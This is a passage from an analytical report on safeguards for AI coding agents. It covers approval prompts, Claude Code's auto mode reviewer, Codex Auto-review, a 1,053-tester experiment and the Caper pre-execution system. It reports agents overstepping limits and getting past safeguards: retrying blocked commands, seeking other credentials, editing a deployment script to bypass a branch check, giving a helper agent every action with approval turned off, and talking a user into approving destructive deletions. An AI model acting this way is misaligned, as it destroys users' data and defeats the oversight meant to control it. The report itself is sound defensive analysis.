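Refusing a deletion stops only that command. The agent still has the task, and if it treats deletion as the solution, it may try to delete another way. OpenAI tested this by starting sessions just after a block. When the block came from Codex's automatic reviewer, GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest reasoning setting tried to get around it in 5% of attempts, mostly by retrying a similar command, while Astra never tried to get around it.

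Both models persisted more when the obstacle was an ordinary "access denied" error or a similar warning. Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of attempts and Astra in 19%. Most of these situations had low stakes, and users often want an agent to look for another way when it hits an error. But a narrower role in the Kiro case would also have produced an access error, and it would have stopped the agent only if the agent couldn't find another credential with wider access.

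For the same reason, a floor also has to cover further attempts at an action the person has refused. If a person refuses `terraform destroy`, the agent may propose deleting the same servers one at a time, using commands that each look less alarming. The program could apply the refusal to the servers themselves, so that any further attempt to delete them in the same session also requires approval.

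The agent's explanation can also make a user less likely to refuse an action. Grigorev approved the deletion of his platform after Claude Code described it as the cleaner option. Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from auto mode's reviewer so that they can't lead it to a bad decision. An approval prompt shown to a user could at least put the facts about the target above the agent's argument for deleting it.

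Astra also worked around checks in two other replayed sessions. In one, a user requested an emergency deployment from unreviewed code, but a safeguard allowed deployments only from the main branch. Astra edited the deployment script to make an exception, then attempted the deployment. In the other, a user asked for an hourly helper agent to monitor and repair failing code checks. Astra gave the helper every available action in the connected chat, code and task systems, turned off approval for individual actions, and scheduled it to run. A minimum approval requirement would not have helped there if the same setting controlled it, so the setting needs to be somewhere the agent can't change it.

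## Whether a person or an automatic reviewer would have refused

In most of the cases so far, the answer to the fourth question has been a guess about how one person would have reacted. Lemkin had forbidden all changes and Craig had told Claude Code to leave his live files alone, so both had good reason to refuse, but they might have approved a prompt without reading it. In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment that measured how often people refused a dangerous command and how often the automatic reviewer in Claude Code's auto mode blocked the same command. The people did very badly. However, they were answering frequent prompts about somebody else's project, whereas a confirmation floor would prompt users rarely and about their own files.

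### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so the dangerous command never ran.

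The testers refused 143 of the dangerous commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's block rate did not change with session length.

Anthropic also reported that auto mode blocked 800 commands that the tester approved, and that testers refused 6 that auto mode allowed. The remaining numbers follow by subtraction:

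| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If either a person's refusal or a block by auto mode is enough to stop a command, the two together stop 943 commands, or 89.6%. Auto mode alone stops 89.0%, so adding a person who answers every prompt raises the share by just over half a percentage point.

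The testers mostly didn't catch the commands that auto mode missed. They refused 6 of the 116 commands it allowed (5%), compared with 15% of those it blocked. If their answers had been unrelated to auto mode's, they would have refused about 16 of the 116. Most likely, some commands were harder for both the testers and auto mode to catch.

Anthropic's post doesn't list the commands or give the number of different ones. If the vendor used only ten or so, the 116 misses could all come from one or two commands that auto mode allowed every time, and the 89% would depend heavily on which commands the vendor had picked. The post also doesn't report how often the testers or auto mode refused harmless commands in the experiment, which matters because a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

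The test may have been easier for auto mode than real work is. The reviewer looks for actions the user did not ask for, and the swapped command was presumably unrelated to the tester's task. In Grigorev's session, `terraform destroy` came after a long effort to remove duplicates and looked like the next step.

Having nothing of their own to lose probably distorted the testers' behavior the most. The environment belonged to the study, and most of them may have assumed that their job was to finish the coding task. A photographer whose pictures are on the drive has more reason to read a command before approving it. On the other hand, people who know they are being evaluated tend to take more care, and the command was "clearly dangerous", unlike many of those in earlier sections.

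It is also unclear how well the testers could read shell commands. Anthropic describes them as professional testers in its text but as "paid developers" in the caption of its chart, which Willison reproduces. Willison found it easy to believe that auto mode does better than people who must constantly approve commands. But he pointed out that 11% of the commands still got through, and he wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claim that auto mode resists instructions planted by attackers. Independent confirmation would be useful for both claims, because Anthropic sells the product and published the experiment to support making auto mode the default.

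### What users approve and reject in their own work

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts, according to the same post. Careful users would do the same if 97% of the prompts were for harmless commands, so the rate alone doesn't show that many users click without reading, which is how Anthropic interprets it. Trębacz and colleagues report that OpenAI's automatic reviewer for Codex approved 99.1% of requests in a sample of OpenAI's internal work, even though it evaluates every request it receives. The experiment is better evidence of inattention, because every tester in it saw a command they should have refused.

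The same users reject 39% of the plans that the agent shows them before it starts work. A plan describes in ordinary language what the agent intends to do. Plans appear far less often than permission prompts and take less technical knowledge to read. The rejection rate suggests that people read requests like these and are willing to say no. But they may reject a plan because they prefer another design or want one detail changed, so the rate does not show that they would notice if a plan endangered a database.

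Anthropic's comparison of harm in real sessions, mentioned in the first section, rated actions from 0 to 10 on two scales: how severe the action was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. On the severity scale, a reversible change in the local workspace, such as overwriting a scratch file, scored 0; deleting rows from a production database scored 7; and irreversible damage to a whole company scored 10. The rates in the first section, 6.3% for manual approval and 2.4% for auto mode, count sessions with an unrequested action of severity 7 or above. Manual approval had the higher rate at every severity level Anthropic tested.

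Users' choice of mode is another reason for caution, besides the selection of flagged sessions discussed earlier. Anthropic had been advising people not to use auto mode in place of careful review of high-stakes infrastructure. Users who followed that advice would have done their riskiest work under manual approval, which could produce much of the gap even if they reviewed well.

A manual session also doesn't guarantee that a person answered a prompt before the harmful action. Nearly half of active command-line users had standing rules that let certain shell commands run without a prompt. Auto mode suspends the broadest of these rules, so the automatic reviewer may have examined commands that nobody saw in the manual sessions. To that extent, the comparison is evidence against standing rules and only weak evidence about human judgment.

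### Whether people would refuse a rare prompt

A confirmation floor would produce very few prompts. In Trębacz and colleagues' snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions, 720 would have interrupted the user, and the automatic reviewer denied only 7 of those. The agent stopped and asked in 3 cases.

The drop from 17% to 5% suggests that frequent prompts make people less careful, so a rare prompt should get more refusals than the 5% found late in long sessions. But the drop may overstate the effect of fatigue. Anthropic doesn't explain how the vendor chose when to make the swap. If it depended on elapsed time, testers who clicked quickly would have gone through more prompts before seeing the dangerous one, and the group with 50 or more prompts would have included more people who were careless from the start.

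The early figure is more worrying as a baseline. About five in six of these testers approved a clearly dangerous command after relatively few prompts, so fatigue from a long session can't explain it. A handful of harmless prompts may be enough to get people into the habit of approving, or the testers may have brought the habit from their own work. Some may not have understood the command, and some may not have cared what happened to a test environment.

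A floor would remove most of the harmless prompts and protect files that the user cares about. Naming the consequence in its prompt would also help users who can't read shell commands. All this suggests that the refusal rate would be well above 17%, but nobody can say how far above. A floor would do less for users who approve because they trust the agent, as Grigorev seems to have done when Claude Code recommended `terraform destroy`. It also wouldn't help if the prompt's wording hid the harm, as a prompt to clear Craig's old test copy would have.

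The 17% and the 39% are therefore the only published figures that are of much use for understanding rare prompts. The 17% is for a dangerous command, though in unfavorable conditions, and the 39% is for a rare, readable request that was not necessarily dangerous.

The missing experiment would combine the two. Developers would work on projects of their own, or for a payment that depended on the state of the files at the end, with an agent that ran everything except the actions on a short list. After some hours or days, they would see one dangerous prompt, with the text swapped as in Anthropic's study so that nothing could go wrong. The researchers would assign each developer at random to one of four conditions:

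| | No routine prompts beforehand | Routine prompts throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt displays only the command | The effect of rarity alone | Close to Anthropic's study |
| Prompt states the consequence | A well-designed floor | The effect of wording alone |

If refusals were high across the bottom row, vendors should focus on describing consequences, and the length of the list would matter less. If they were high only in the left column, vendors would have to keep the list very short. Another group would need to see a harmless prompt of the same design, to check that people weren't just refusing anything unusual.

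The experiment would need many participants, because each can give only one useful answer before the first false alarm reveals the purpose, and each answer may take days to collect. Anthropic could get a rougher result from its own records. Claude Code already shows a fixed deletion prompt to people in bypass mode, the setting in which a quarter of interactive sessions started in June. The approval rate for that prompt would show how people respond when they have switched off almost every other prompt. Neither of Anthropic's two posts on auto mode's performance reports this rate. Some approvals would be for deletions the user wanted, so interpreting the rate would also require a sample of cases.

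### How auto mode reviews an action

In auto mode, the reviewer examines only some of the agent's actions. Anthropic described the process when it released the mode in March 2026:

1. Actions that cannot change anything, such as reading or searching files, run without review. So do commands that match a narrow rule of the user's.
2. Edits to files inside the project also run without review, because the user can inspect them through version control.
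3. Everything else goes to the reviewer, including shell commands, web requests and file operations outside the project. A fast first stage answers only yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt.
4. If the first stage says to block, the model receives the same material again and reasons about it before it makes the final decision.

The second stage greatly reduces false alarms. In a sample of 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees, the first stage wrongly flagged 8.5% of the harmless actions, while the full process blocked 0.4% of them.

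The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the commands' output. Suppose a user writes, "Please fix the failing login test." The agent lists the databases on the server, finds one called `auth_old`, explains that it is a leftover from testing, and proposes `dropdb auth_old`. The reviewer receives the request and both commands, but not the list of databases or the claim that `auth_old` is a leftover. It would probably block the deletion, because a request to fix a test doesn't authorize removing a database.

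If the user had instead written "Delete the old login database", the reviewer would probably approve the same command, even if customers were still using `auth_old`, because nothing in its material would show this.

When Anthropic also gave the reviewer the explanations and the output, the reviewer was worse at identifying actions that went beyond the request. A version that received only the commands missed the fewest of these actions, but it also blocked actions that users had clearly requested.

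The default rules have grown considerably since March. By September, Anthropic listed production deployments, database migrations and mass deletion in cloud storage among the actions the reviewer blocks. The reviewer also blocks commands with a flag that disables a safety guard, and commands removing any resource holding data that the agent did not create and the user did not name.

That last rule closely describes the PocketOS deletion, and an older rule against searching for usable tokens would have applied before the deletion, although PocketOS was using Cursor. The rules give much less protection against `prisma migrate diff`, which looks like it only inspects, or in cases like Lemos's tests, where the harm depended on a database address in the settings.

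Users can write an "ask" rule for actions they want a person to approve or refuse. Claude Code then prompts whenever the agent tries a matching command, in every mode, including bypass mode. A rule covering `terraform destroy` takes one line, but users have to foresee the danger to write it.

#### The return to manual approval

When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way without trying to get around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in total, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to prompting the user. Any allowed action resets the count of consecutive blocks but not the total. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the prompted action. In March, a session with no interactive user ended when it reached either limit.

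The limit stops an agent that keeps attempting something the reviewer won't allow. It also hands some of the most doubtful actions to a person, and in Anthropic's experiment the testers approved 800 (85%) of the 937 commands that auto mode had blocked. A user who has just seen several blocks is probably more suspicious than those testers, who had no warning, but may also be irritated that the program seems overcautious.

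Users don't have to wait for the limit, because Claude Code keeps a list of recently denied actions and lets them retry one with manual approval. This is useful when the reviewer is wrong. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto since mid-May contained at least one block, so people will have many chances to overrule the reviewer.

### How often auto mode misses a dangerous action

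Anthropic has published several miss rates, each from a different kind of test:

| Test of auto mode | Dangerous actions allowed |
|---|---|
| 52 real actions that went beyond the request, March | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out, March | 5.7% |
| The commands from the 1,053-tester experiment, August | 11% |
| Artificial attacks devised with Apollo Research, after improvements | 7% |

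The 17% figure is the most relevant to the losses in this report because it comes from the actions of agents that were trying to help. It is also the least precise, since it is based on only 52 actions, and sampling error alone could put the true rate anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The 7% figure comes from deliberately malicious actions that Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted into real coding sessions, and Anthropic warns against treating it as a rate for ordinary use.

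In most of the March misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. One user had said "Clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the reviewer treated this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. The reasoning after the first stage removes false alarms, but it also leads the reviewer to allow some dangerous actions. The first stage alone would have allowed only 6.6% of the 52 actions.

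Any reviewer that respects the user's wishes will have trouble when, like Grigorev, the user has approved the right words for the wrong target.

An independent test in April found a far higher miss rate. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code's auto mode on 128 requests for routine jobs such as deleting old branches, cancelling jobs on a shared computing cluster and restarting faulty services. Each environment contained both items the user had authorized the agent to change and very similar ones it had to leave alone. Auto mode let through roughly four in five of the unsafe actions and blocked close to a third of the safe shell commands its reviewer examined.

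This doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, as Ji and colleagues themselves stress. Several differences push their figure up:

- They chose requests that sit on the boundary of what the user authorized, while Anthropic collected accidents from ordinary work, where the overreach is often plainer.
- More than a third of the actions were edits to project files, which auto mode allows without review. In some jobs the expected command was missing, so the agent changed the file that recorded the jobs or stored objects. Every unsafe edit of this kind counted as a miss.
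- The right answer often depended on who owned a branch or a job, and that information was in command output that the reviewer doesn't receive.

The reviewer also allowed well over half of the unsafe actions it did examine, so the unreviewed edits are only part of the explanation. The test used one model and imitation tools, and it predates many of Anthropic's rules, so the reviewer may approve fewer unsafe actions today. Even so, people make requests like "clean up my old branches" every day. Compared with bypass mode, auto mode increased the share of jobs the agent finished safely by only about three percentage points.

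In March, Anthropic conceded that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully, and in August it still advised users to review high-stakes production changes themselves. That advice is consistent with the 1,053-tester experiment only if such changes are rare enough for the user to pay attention to each one. A floor depends on the same assumption. Given the published miss rates, Cherny's assurance to Cook that auto mode would almost certainly have blocked the deletion seems a little too confident, unless he had seen the command.

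### Codex's Auto-review

According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer for Codex considers only requests to go beyond the sandbox. A deletion inside the project folder therefore runs without review, but the reviewer does consider one aimed at the home directory.

| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| What it reviews | Most shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project | Requests to go beyond the sandbox, and some calls to connected tools |
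| Output of earlier commands | Withheld | Included in part |
| Can look things up | Limited information, such as the state of a Git project | Yes, with read-only checks |
| After repeated blocks | Returns to manual approval after 3 in a row or 20 in total | Ends the current turn after 3 in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews |

Because Codex's reviewer can read output and run read-only checks, it could in principle detect that a folder contains links or that a job belongs to a colleague. OpenAI says the reviewer rarely uses these checks. The output it reads can also contain text planted by an attacker.

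A user can override a denial in Codex, but only for one retry of that exact action. The reviewer is given the user's decision when it checks the retry, and can still refuse. Approving out of habit therefore has less effect than in Claude Code, where the retry goes to manual approval.

Trębacz and colleagues report that Auto-review denied 90.3% of artificial cases in which an agent went too far, including irreversible operations. It missed the other 9.7%, which is close to the 11% that auto mode missed in Anthropic's experiment, but the cases were different, so the two numbers can't be used to rank the products.

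Anthropic commissioned the testing company Trajectory Labs to compare auto mode directly with Auto-review, using instructions that an attacker had planted in web pages and other material. None of the attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. This is only weak evidence about the reviewers themselves, because recent Claude models resisted almost all the attacks in bypass mode too. The comparison also didn't cover accidents.

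### Reviewing what a command does

Both products judge an action mainly before it runs, so both have difficulty when the harmful instructions are in a file that the command runs. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean && make`, which developers use to delete old build output and build again. The `clean` part runs instructions from the project's Makefile. The same command deletes `build/` in one project and the source code and `.git` folder in another.

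Wu and colleagues built a system called Caper that runs the command first and decides afterwards:

1. Caper saves a snapshot of the container in which the agent is working.
2. It runs the command there with the network off, and records which files change, which secrets the command reads and which connections it attempts.
3. A model compares a short report of these effects with the user's request.
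4. If the model approves, Caper keeps the result. If it refuses, Caper restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason.

Caper and six existing systems, including auto mode, were tested on 102 tasks in which an innocent-looking command started a tool that deleted or overwrote a protected file. Each task also had a harmless version, in which the same command started a harmless tool. With the existing systems, between 35.3% and 94.1% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, compared with 7.8% with Caper, which blocked 1% of the harmless versions. On a separate set of 682 tasks with more varied dangers, 14.8% to 21.2% ended in harm with the existing systems and 6.7% with Caper.

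Wu and colleagues designed the 102 tasks to expose the weakness that Caper addresses, so the gap would be smaller in ordinary work. They also ran auto mode with an OpenAI model as its reviewer and another company's model as the agent, so the results don't measure the product Anthropic sells. The results do show that a reviewer can be much more accurate when it knows an action's effects, and a person answering a prompt would benefit from the same information.

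Caper would have suited the accidents in which a script or a loop destroyed more files than anyone expected. If Craig's mirror and live project had both been in the container, Caper's report would have listed the deletions outside the mirror, and refusing the changes would have restored the files. For the bulk rename, the report would have shown 883 photographs reduced to one.

Caper's trial run is much less useful for commands that affect cloud services and remote databases, because restoring a snapshot can't undo anything outside the container. Caper therefore blocks outgoing connections during the trial run. For the PocketOS deletion, its report could have shown that the command tried to contact Railway, but not that the volume held the production database.
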